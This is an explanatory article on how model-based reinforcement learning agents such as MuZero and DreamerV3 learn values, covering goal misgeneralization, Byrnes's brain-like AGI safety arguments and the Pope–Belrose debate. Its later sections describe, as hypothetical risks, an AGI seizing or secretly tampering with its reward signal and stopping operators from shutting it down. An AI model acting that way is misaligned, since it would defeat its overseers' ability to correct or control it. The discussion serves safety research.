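# What model-based reinforcement learning agents show about how learned values generalize

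## How a model-based agent learns what to value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict what will follow from its actions. Well-known examples are MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, and DreamerV3, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations from human players. Such an agent also learns to estimate how good each situation is. In that sense it comes to value some things over others, though not necessarily the things its designers intended.

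Some proposals for brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most intellectual work, describe a system with the same main parts as today's model-based agents: a learned model of the world, built-in rewards, and learned values attached to whatever the model represents. Today's agents are far simpler, but researchers can change their surroundings, replace their parts and see what they pursue.

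### Reward and value

Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment enters a new state. A reward function, a fixed rule that the designers write, gives each step a numerical score. The agent's policy is its way of picking actions, and the goal of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

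The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by γ. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0 the agent ignores everything beyond the next reward, and with γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce a reward's value at all.

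Rewards are often rare, so the agent needs some measure of progress between them. The value function, or critic, supplies it: a learned estimate of the total discounted reward from a given state onward. Agents commonly learn it by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the agent moves its old estimate toward a better-informed one, made of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has just entered:

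V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The old state is s, the new state is s′, and the reward is r. The term in brackets is the TD error, and the learning rate η (eta) sets the fraction of that error that the update removes.

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock just past C. Docking gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and no other step gives a reward. All values start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. On the first run, the robot steps from C into the dock, and V(C) rises from 0 to 0.5. V(B) stays at 0 because C still had a value of 0 when the robot entered it. On the second run, the robot steps from B to C, which now has a value of 0.5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the TD error is 0.45, and V(B) becomes 0.225. After many runs, the values settle at 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A.

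An agent that sees through a camera cannot store a separate value for every situation, so it computes value from features, each with an adjustable weight. A TD update changes each weight according to how much it affects the current estimate. This process, called credit assignment, determines which represented features gain value when the agent receives a reward, and it can go wrong without any visible sign.

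Suppose a green lamp hangs over every dock in training. The critic adds up two weights, one for "dock here" and one for "lamp here", both starting at 0. A TD error of 1 with η = 0.5 raises each weight to 0.5. The sum is now 1, which is correct for every scene in training, so the error falls to 0 and neither weight changes again. But the critic assigns 0.5 to a lamp with no dock beneath it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also attributes this problem to features that occur together and predict reward in training, but not elsewhere.

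### The world model and its two uses

The world model does its predicting in a compressed internal code, the latent state. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the usual procedure. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. The policy proposes an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and the cycle repeats from that predicted state without any new observation. The product is an imagined rollout. (Oh keeps the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment.)

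Another learned part, the reward predictor, estimates the immediate reward of each imagined state. It is easily confused with the reward function, which scores real events and shows the agent only its outputs. During an imagined rollout, the agent must rely on the predictor alone for rewards.

Compression also limits what can gain value, because the critic cannot give weight to anything the latent state omits. Murphy points out that a model trained to predict whole images may use its limited capacity on the background, which fills more pixels than a small moving object. Other world models, including MuZero's, are trained to predict quantities such as reward and value instead.

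One of the two main ways agents use the model is to search at decision time. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves. The TD-MPC family of robot-control agents samples many candidate action sequences, simulates each one with the model, scores them and shifts the sampling toward the better ones. The agent then carries out only the first action and starts over (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026, *Beyond Policy Alignment*).

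DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts to train an actor, a network that maps the latent state directly to an action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), agents of this type start each rollout from a real remembered state, the reward predictor scores each step, and the critic estimates the value of what would come after the rollout ends. When the agent acts, the actor chooses the action without using rollouts, the reward predictor or the critic.

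This difference matters when inferring what an agent values. In a searching agent, a change to the reward predictor or the critic can alter the next choice. An actor's behavior doesn't change until it is trained further, so it may keep pursuing something to which the critic no longer assigns a high value.

### What a plan is worth, and where the estimate fails

A searching agent scores a plan of H steps by adding up the predicted rewards, each with its discount, and then adding the discounted critic value of the last imagined state:

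estimated value = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γᴴV(z_H)

R is the reward predictor, V the critic, z an imagined latent state and a an action. The estimate can differ from the true return if the model predicts events that would not happen (dynamics error), if the reward predictor wrongly estimates the reward for the imagined events, or if the critic wrongly estimates the return expected from the last imagined state.

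Suppose the robot keeps working after it docks and considers a three-step plan with γ = 0.9. Its model predicts that it will pass through a doorway and dock on the third step. But the door is actually shut, so following the plan would leave the robot in front of it with a long detour still to make.

| | Agent's estimate | True worth of the imagined events | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
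| Rewards at steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward at step 3 (weight 0.81) | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value after step 3 (weight 0.729) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Discounted total | 3.16 | 2.27 | 0.73 |

The estimate is too high by 2.43. The reward predictor accounts for 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.16 of that and the critic for 0.729 × 1 = 0.73. The remaining 1.54 is dynamics error, the difference between the true value of the imagined events and the value of the real ones. This split is exact as long as each imagined state corresponds to some possible situation. A latent state that corresponds to none has no true reward, so how to divide the error between dynamics and reward becomes a matter of convention.

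How far ahead the agent plans shifts the balance among the three. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a bound on the loss from planning with an imperfect model and critic. An H-step planner's exposure to critic error is at most γᴴ⁻¹ times that of a one-step planner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that multiplier is 0.81 for three steps and about 0.14 for twenty. But planning further ahead increases exposure to dynamics error, because each prediction starts from the last one. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models whose states are networks of linked nodes. In their bound, the part due to wrong imagined states grows faster than the horizon once errors multiply more quickly than the discount shrinks them, while the reward model's error adds at most a fixed amount per step.

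In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) give reward errors and dynamics errors separate multipliers for agents that learn from imagined rollouts. The worst-case reward error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The multiplier on dynamics error depends on how fast small differences between states grow and how sharply reward varies with them. At the same γ, it is 90 if the differences stay the same size, reward varies one for one with the state, and the policy does not react to the differences. The resulting upper bound is a poor estimate of the real gap, typically overshooting it about 65-fold across 525 test configurations. A result more directly relevant to values is that random noise in the rewards averages out over many rollouts, but a systematic bias keeps pushing the policy in the same wrong direction however many rollouts the agent imagines.

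A reward predictor can also be accurate on real states but poor on imagined ones, which may be unlike any in its training data. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) therefore treats accuracy on the model's own "hallucinated" states as a quantity to measure separately. As *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) explains, agents in the TD-MPC family train the reward predictor to output the true reward from imagined latent states, the kind of input it receives during planning.

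Critic error can be very large in practice. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value estimates of the critic in TD-MPC2, a widely used member of the family, with the returns its actor earned. The critic overestimated these returns by 15% on a simple hopping robot and by 2,159% on a simulated humanoid learning to run.

More experience does not necessarily correct an overestimated value, as Lin and colleagues show with a six-state example. A planner that looks one step ahead finds a better reward elsewhere, so it never visits the overrated state and never collects the data that would correct the error. The error causes harm later, when the agent starts from a different state. A greedy agent with no lookahead would have entered the overrated state and corrected its estimate. Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe the same dependence as a closed loop, in which the planner's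 choices produce the data, the data train the critic, and the critic scores the next plans.

### Intended concept, proxy or model error

A robot that heads for the lamp and one that heads for the dock may have identical errors throughout training, so none of these error sizes shows what an agent has come to value. The difference appears in the robots' behavior, or in the scores inside them, when somebody changes the situation.

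Three outcomes are possible for an agent that remains competent. It may pursue the intended concept, the feature of the world that the reward was meant to teach (the dock). It may pursue a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended concept in training but may not accompany it later (the lamp). Or it may exploit the model, choosing behavior that scores well in the world model because the model is wrong, as when the robot drives at a shut door.

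To test whether the agent values the dock or the lamp, an experimenter freezes its learning and puts the two in different rooms. Without the freeze, the agent might correct itself during the test. The test also needs more than one layout, because a critic can overrate a particular spot for no identifiable reason. The lamp counts as a proxy only if the agent is still drawn to it when it is moved to other rooms.

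To test for model exploitation, the experimenter keeps the reward predictor and critic fixed and replaces the imagined dynamics with the real ones. The experimenter runs each candidate plan in the environment or an exact simulator, encodes what happens, and scores the result with the same predictor and critic. The plan that goes through the shut door loses its high score, but the plan that leads to the lamp keeps it because the lamp is really there and the fault is in what the agent values. DreamerV3 acts without search, so the experimenter has to retrain an agent like it on the corrected dynamics before using its behavior to tell whether the fault is in the dynamics model or the values.

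A robot that spins in circles once the lamp has moved fits none of the three. It has lost its competence, and its behavior gives little evidence about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term in its title only for a system that keeps robust capabilities while pursuing an undesired goal. It classes a system that could not have pursued the intended goal as a failure of capability. The lamp test therefore needs a control showing that the robot can find the dock in the new rooms when the lamp still hangs above it. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally, so behavior can establish goal misgeneralization without showing where in the agent the proxy is.

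The two kinds of failure are harder to distinguish in agents that plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose their own targets and sometimes propose impossible ones. Judging whether a target is reachable is a matter of competence, but an agent that judges badly will also favor targets it should have rejected, so better judgment reduces both kinds of failure.

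In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a planner with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Better transition predictions would probably make it more competent in new situations. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, they could also worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more skillfully toward the wrong goal. For example, a robot that has wrongly learned to value reaching a lamp would reach it sooner if it also learned which doors are shut.

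## What the brain-like AGI proposal predicts about learned values

Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts last revised in 2026, gives a detailed account of how a brain-like AGI would come to value things. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), argues that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet reproduced in software. If engineers did reproduce it, they would have to decide what to reward, and the machine would learn its desires from those rewards. Byrnes presents the neuroscience as his own current beliefs and doesn't claim that the field agrees with him.

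### How thoughts gain value

In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. It starts out producing random outputs and becomes useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits, which come largely from the genes, raise goosebumps in the cold and send the Learning Subsystem reward signals for things like eating when hungry. An AGI's programmers would write the Steering Subsystem as ordinary code and could make it reward anything they liked, such as a rise in a company's bank balance.

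The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what learned concepts mean. Each brain develops its own neurons for debt or soy sauce, so the genes cannot specify a circuit that connects to them. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a single Steering Subsystem signal from whatever the person is thinking. One might predict a sweet taste, and another the release of a stress hormone. The most important one is the value function, which predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of how good or bad a thought is.

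Suppose someone feels cold downstairs. The Thought Generator, which combines the world model with the actor, produces the thought of fetching a sweater. The Thought Assessors score the thought, and their valence guess is positive. If it had been strongly negative, the brain would have dropped the thought and produced another. The Steering Subsystem can accept the guess or override it. While the person is climbing the stairs, there is no evidence either way, so the Steering Subsystem accepts the guess and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect the warmth and override the guess with their own signal. The difference between the guess and that signal trains the predictor.

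This is close to temporal-difference learning but can be much faster. In the corridor example, value moved back one cell on each run. In Byrnes's model, the concept "I'm fetching my sweater" is active both at the bottom of the stairs and when the warmth arrives, so one success can give the whole plan a positive value.

### Outer and inner alignment

In the tenth post, *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways this process can go wrong. An AGI is outer-aligned if its reward function gives higher rewards when the AGI does what its designers intended than when it doesn't. It is inner-aligned if its value function scores each plan by the reward that carrying it out would actually bring. An AGI with both properties tries to do what its designers intended.

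A boat in the racing game Coast Runners collected points by circling endlessly instead of following the course. This was a failure of outer alignment, because the reward function didn't capture what the designers wanted. The robot that heads for a lamp with no dock beneath it fails on inner alignment, because its reward function was right but the critic learned the wrong thing from it.

Byrnes uses "inner misalignment" almost interchangeably with "goal misgeneralization", but his definition is broader and covers any plan that the value function scores wrongly. The 2,159% overestimate in TD-MPC2's humanoid would count, though such an error isn't by itself evidence that the agent learned a different goal.

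Most of Byrnes's argument assumes a reward, such as a chess win or a game score, that depends only on the agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. He expects such rewards to produce badly misaligned AGI, and thinks a safe design would need rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking.

### Six predictions

Byrnes wrote about brain-like AGI, which doesn't exist yet, but six of his claims apply to any agent with a learned world model and a critic, so researchers can test them now.

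The proposal's first prediction is that an agent can value only what its world model represents. Someone might enjoy an unfamiliar pattern when they first encounter it, but they can't want it or plan for it beforehand. If the world model has no concept that matches the reward well, credit has to go to some other concept. In an engineered agent, part of this prediction is true by construction, because the critic's only input is the latent state. The open question is what the agent pursues when the intended concept is missing. Researchers test what a latent state contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the feature is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe can't extract.

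The second claim is that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If an agent has been caught every time it lied, a penalty for lying fits that history as well as a penalty for getting caught. Similarly, the robot's critic fits the training data whenever its weights for "dock here" and "lamp here" add up to 1. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1, which would give a lamp without a dock a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, respectively. With ten features that always appear together, nine of the weights can take any value and the tenth can still make the total right. These alternatives exist, but learning might consistently favor one of them. An experimenter can check by training many copies of an agent from different random starting weights and then testing them with the features separated.

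Third, Byrnes expects credit to go to whatever thought is active when the reward signal arrives. A person who wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. Once one concept predicts the reward well, the prediction error disappears and other concepts stop gaining value. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, an effect found in conditioning experiments. Suppose the robot first trains in fog, where it can see the lamps but not the docks beneath them. The lamp's weight climbs to about 1. When the fog lifts, the critic already predicts the reward, so the error is about 0 and the dock's weight barely changes. The lamp loses its credit only if lamps start to appear without docks, which brings the error back.

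Animals show exceptions to this simple rule. Rats readily learn to connect a sound with a shock and a taste with nausea, but not a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. They also connect nausea with tastes from a few hours earlier. Byrnes's explanation is that taste neurons stay flagged for hours after they fire. The designers of an engineered agent make similar choices when they decide what the critic receives as input and how far back in time each update reaches.

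The fourth prediction is that the value function is least reliable on novel plans, because it can only match pieces of a new plan to pieces of old ones. Byrnes considers this especially serious because coming up with new ideas is the essence of intelligence. A test of this prediction has to separate the value function's errors from those of the world model, which also tends to be worse in unfamiliar situations. Using an agent that plans with the exact rules of its environment avoids this problem.

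Fifth, the part that proposes plans works against the part that scores them. The Thought Generator searches for thoughts with high scores, so it also finds thoughts whose scores are too high. Selection alone is enough to inflate scores. If a planner picks the highest-scoring of several equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5 on average with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Inflated scores therefore only weakly support the prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if real returns fell as the agent searched more.

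The last prediction is that an agent acts on its current value estimates even when its world model implies a different reward. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and though he knows it would cause intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. People get addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it, because the value function learns strongly from direct experience and only weakly from information.

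In engineered agents, new information about a reward within the planning horizon can change a planner's choice at once, but a more distant reward can influence it only through the critic. A fair test therefore puts the conflicting reward beyond the horizon. Byrnes's model allows an exception. When the body runs short of salt, the Steering Subsystem can start to favor any thought that predicts a salty taste, before the value function has learned anything new. A critic that estimates only total reward would have to learn the change first.

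| Prediction | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only concepts in the world model can have value | An agent whose latent state omits the rewarded object pursues a substitute, and switches after retraining with a latent state that includes the object | An agent competently seeks an object that thorough probing can't find in its latent state |
| 2. Many value functions fit one reward history | Copies that behave alike in training pursue different features once an experimenter separates them | Nearly all copies pursue the intended concept in every new layout |
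| 3. Credit goes to what is represented at the time, and the first good predictor keeps it | Agents that saw lamps first keep pursuing lamps, and agents that saw docks first keep pursuing docks | The order makes no difference, or a later concept takes over while the earlier one still predicts reward perfectly |
| 4. The value function is least reliable on novel plans | With exact dynamics, critic error grows as plans become less like past experience | Critic error is no larger on novel plans than on familiar ones |
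| 5. Proposing and scoring work at cross-purposes | More search selects plans with more inflated scores, and real returns eventually fall | More search keeps raising real returns, and the inflation stays small |
| 6. Current value estimates control behavior | The agent follows an outdated critic although its world model predicts more reward elsewhere | The agent changes course when its world model changes, before the critic does |

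### When an accurate value function is dangerous

Byrnes argues that a perfectly accurate value function would create a new problem, even if it solved most of these. The AGI might find a way to seize its own reward signal. Rats did something similar in experiments that Olds reported in 1958. They pressed a lever that sent current into their own brains, and could go on for 24 hours without stopping to eat, until they collapsed.

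Suppose honest work brings the AGI a reward of 1 a day, and seizing control of its reward signal would bring 1,000. A perfectly accurate value function gives the plan to seize the signal a far higher score, so the AGI carries it out. A value function that gives this plan a low score prevents that, but the score is wrong, which Byrnes defines as inner misalignment. The plan would also endanger people, because an AGI that expected its operators to shut it down and repair the fault would have a reason to stop them first.

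Byrnes responds by giving up accuracy as the standard. He calls a credit-assignment update good if it brings the value function closer to the designers' intention and bad if it moves it further away. An update that gave a high value to secretly tampering with the reward would be bad, even though it would improve the agent's predictions. He doesn't have a method for preventing that update. An AGI that has only reasoned about tampering might assign it little value, as Byrnes does with cocaine, but tampering once could change that.

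This also limits what a good result in a game can show. No chess move can change the code that computes the reward, so in chess a more accurate critic is a better one. An agent could pass every test of its chess values and still tamper with its reward if it had the chance.

A better world model can also do harm, as Ngo and colleagues argued about agents with a biased reward model. The robot that prefers lamps might know so little about the doors that it ends up in the dock room by accident in 40% of its runs. Once it learns which doors are open, it never docks. This harm requires a consistent bias. If the reward model's errors are scattered and don't favor a particular wrong goal, better predictions should usually help.

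Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, an earlier agent that searches for action sequences with high predicted reward, to explain what it would mean for such an agent to have a goal. They would say PlaNet plans toward a goal if its reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes. It is unclear which representations PlaNet learned, but they find better evidence in AlphaZero, a board-game program that learned human chess concepts such as king safety.

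### The case for expecting good values

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are much more optimistic. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) and *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* both criticize the essay and quote it at length.

Pope and Belrose argue that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them, and children learn them within a few years. Science and technology, by contrast, are so complex that people have to divide the work among specialists. An AI could therefore learn morality early, before it becomes powerful, and would then want to stay moral as its abilities grew. In Byrnes's terms, the intended concept would be the first good predictor of reward, so "Finders Keepers" would protect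 it.

They also expect training to remove hidden motives. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, can change every part of the network. Circuitry for a secret plan to kill people would contribute nothing to performance, so gradient descent would turn it into something more useful. Developers can also reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. Most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well, even though their parents can do none of this.

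Pope is also a leading researcher in shard theory, which he discussed in an interview with AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast. Shard theory starts from how people form values over their lifetimes and suggests that even a superhuman AI might have a mixture of desires, each active in certain contexts, instead of a single quantity that it maximizes. For example, a robot might be drawn to docks when its battery is low and to lamps when it is dark. If values work like this, a mistaken desire would compete with others instead of controlling every decision. The agent would also seize the reward signal only if doing so served desires it had formed before it knew the signal existed.

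### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes's main objection is that Pope and Belrose take their evidence from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which he thinks is why they often follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AGI would instead get its desires from rewards. He finds many of the essay's optimistic arguments plausible if developers train future AI much as they train language models, but also some pessimistic arguments. Belrose has rejected this objection, replying that the arguments hold for a very wide range of systems, as long as developers align them by directly optimizing their internals.

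Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts don't necessarily erase it. He guesses that TD learning, which makes most of the changes to desires in actor-critic agents, is a much cruder tool than gradient descent. That contrast is too simple for agents like DreamerV3, which use gradient descent to train their critics on TD-style targets. It matters more whether the desire ever causes an error. If a preference for lamps never leads to a prediction that experience contradicts, there is no TD error to remove it. Pope and Belrose's argument implies that the network would still eventually reuse the weights that encode the preference. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent such a preference, training it for a long time on tasks where the preference makes no difference, and checking whether the preference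 remains.

Repeatable experiments are also harder with an agent that never stops learning. Reading a newspaper after a test, for example, changes the weights that were tested. Belrose answers that experimenters can let the agent learn in various environments as part of the experiment. She adds that the instability of continual learning hurts an agent's abilities as well as its alignment, so a pessimist would have to show that alignment suffers more.

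Byrnes doesn't find the example of well-raised children reassuring, because he credits evolution more than parents for how they turn out. He thinks the innate drives behind compassion and similar feelings would probably take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to write down, and nobody knows what those lines are. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), he attributes much of what is reassuring about human behavior to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. An AGI would have such a drive only if its programmers worked out how to include it.

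An AI could also learn what people value without adopting those values. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens announce that they created humanity and meant people to eat their own children. Even if the aliens could prove it, people would understand what they were meant to do and still refuse.

*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* argues that morality learned first may not last. As training continues, more general problem-solving machinery may replace the simpler machinery a network started with. The new machinery could score well with many different goals, so gradient descent would not specifically favor keeping the old ones.

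An agent that learned to value docks first and kept pursuing them would fit both Byrnes's third prediction and Pope and Belrose's hopes. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter would have to make the dock and the lamp available from the start, see which the agent values first, and check whether that preference lasts as the agent becomes more capable.

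## MuZero and the plans it has not tried

MuZero is convenient for testing Byrnes's fourth prediction, that a value function is least reliable on novel plans. It compares imagined plans before every move, and one part of its search steers it toward familiar actions. Researchers can remove that part and see how the agent handles plans it would otherwise have ignored.

### How MuZero chooses a move

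MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, plays board games using their exact rules, but MuZero has to learn a substitute from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built this substitute from three learned functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

The representation function encodes recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, as a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and outputs the immediate reward and the next latent state, so it includes the reward predictor. The prediction function serves as the critic by outputting a value for a latent state. It also outputs a probability for each possible action. These probabilities are the policy prior, a quick estimate of which action the search will select.

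Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from the current latent state, the root. One pass through the tree is a simulation, and it has three stages:

1. **Selection.** From the root, the search keeps following the action with the highest selection score until it reaches one it hasn't tried.
2. **Expansion.** The dynamics function computes the reward and the next latent state for that action. The prediction function supplies the new state's value and policy prior.
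3. **Backup.** The search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new state. It averages this total into its estimate for each action on the path.

The selection score is:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return that the search has found so far for action a in state s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the prior probability of the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N(s). The first term favors actions with high average returns so far, and the second favors actions with a high prior probability and few visits.

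MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks an action at random, with better odds for actions that received more visits at the root. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, and its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%.

### What the latent state has to contain

MuZero trains on stored segments of its own games. It encodes a real observation, then applies the dynamics function five times in a row, using the actions the agent took but none of the later observations. Three losses measure its errors at each step. The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the one the agent received. The value loss compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The policy loss compares the prior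 with the share of visits each action received when the agent searched at that point.

Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, that is the whole training signal. The latent state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage.

A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the same value as the real environment for every policy in the set, even if it is wrong about everything else.

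Suppose the robot from the corridor example always turns left at a junction. A model that wrongly places a second dock down the right-hand corridor is still value-equivalent for that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that fewer models are value-equivalent as the set of policies and value functions grows, until only the true dynamics remain. MuZero trains on the small set of policies it has already followed.

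This also bears on Byrnes's first prediction, that an agent can value only what its world model represents. If every dock in training has a lamp above it, one feature meaning "lamp or dock" reduces all three losses as much as two separate features would. A critic that receives only the combined feature can't prefer docks to lamps.

Some studies have looked for such gaps by training a decoder, a network that redraws the screen from a latent state. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) did this for the maze game Chaser, without letting the decoder influence the latent states. The current latent state held the character's exact position, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. However, a decoder can miss information that a latent state contains. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found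 that decoded pictures of Breakout lacked the ball, though an agent can hardly play the game without tracking it.

MuZero's search can also reach situations that could not really occur, because it checks for legal moves only at the root. In Gomoku, where the aim is five stones in a row, Guei and colleagues found branches of the search that placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. The decoded boards were blurry, but the values, which the search uses to choose a move, stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

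### How wrong the model is about other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is value-equivalent and whether it helps the agent find better policies. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 for 1 million steps on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 for 500,000 steps on Breakout. They saved copies of each agent during training.

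Their measure, value prediction error, compares real and predicted rewards for a fixed sequence of actions from a real state. It is the absolute difference between the discounted sum of rewards the sequence earns in the environment and the discounted sum the model predicts. For example, if a sequence earns 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts 1, 1 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.81. To evaluate a policy, they average the signed differences over the sequences the policy would choose, then take the absolute value. The measure covers only the representation and dynamics functions, not the critic.

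The first test used each agent's own policy over as many steps as the model had unrolled in training, which was up to 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. So the model was not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

Next, He and colleagues measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, so each state has 256 possible sequences. In all three games, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The trend became clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices were becoming less varied.

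No sensible player would try most of those 256 sequences, so errors on them might not matter much. He and colleagues therefore took the model from one point in an agent's training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later policies. If the model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching it more deeply won't help the agent find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, errors were much larger in all three games but followed the same general pattern.

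Past experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Guei and colleagues compared a trained agent's errors on games from the beginning and end of its training. The errors were generally larger on the early games, although the agent had played them itself. A plan that the agent abandoned long ago can be effectively new to its current model.

He and colleagues' measure is limited because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A model that underrates a good plan makes the agent miss an opportunity, while a model that overrates a bad plan gives the agent an error to exploit.

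### Searching without the policy prior

He et al. then let the agents plan. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the critic and had the search estimate each new state's value by playing random actions in the model. They compared the learned model with the true one, and the usual policy prior with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so doesn't favor familiar ones.

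| Game | Learned model with the policy prior | Learned model with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Beats playing straight from the prior, given enough simulations, but gains little compared with the true model | Works to some degree, but far less well than the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Same as Cart Pole | Fails completely |
| Breakout | Improves with more simulations but never beats the prior | Fails completely |

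Random play is unfamiliar behavior, so this test was harsher than MuZero's ordinary search, which relies on the critic. But a check in Cart Pole supports the researchers' explanation. Compared with a search using a uniform prior, a search guided by MuZero's policy prior imagined paths closer to the agent's usual behavior, and the model made smaller errors along them.

The selection formula shows how strong this protection is. Suppose a familiar action has a prior probability of 0.99 and an average return of 0.5, and another action has a prior of 0.01. The second action is worthless, but the faulty model would score it 0.9. An untried action starts with a Q of 0, so the search won't try this one until about simulation 1,600, which is twice MuZero's budget in Go and 32 times its budget in Atari. With a uniform prior, the search tries the action on the third simulation, finds the inflated score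 and spends most of its remaining visits there.

The prior would exclude the action just as strongly if its true value were 0.9. It also preserves the error, much as lookahead did in the six-state example. The agent rarely plays an action that gets few visits, so it gathers little data to correct the estimate. The next round of training then trains the prior to match the low visit count.

MuZero partly remedies this by mixing random noise into the prior at the root during training, so it sometimes plays odd moves. But long plans made up of odd moves remain very rare. If each odd move has a 5% chance, ten in a row will happen about once in 10 trillion attempts.

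The weakness therefore doesn't show in ordinary behavior. A robot whose model wrongly includes a dock on the right could turn left for years and look well calibrated. The error would matter only if someone gave the robot a larger search budget or a different planner, or blocked the left-hand corridor.

### More search and different search

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) made several of these changes. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

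Agents that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search at test time reached a median of 46.7%, compared with 90.3% for agents that used full search in training but acted directly from the prior at test time. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, test-time search added 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from it.

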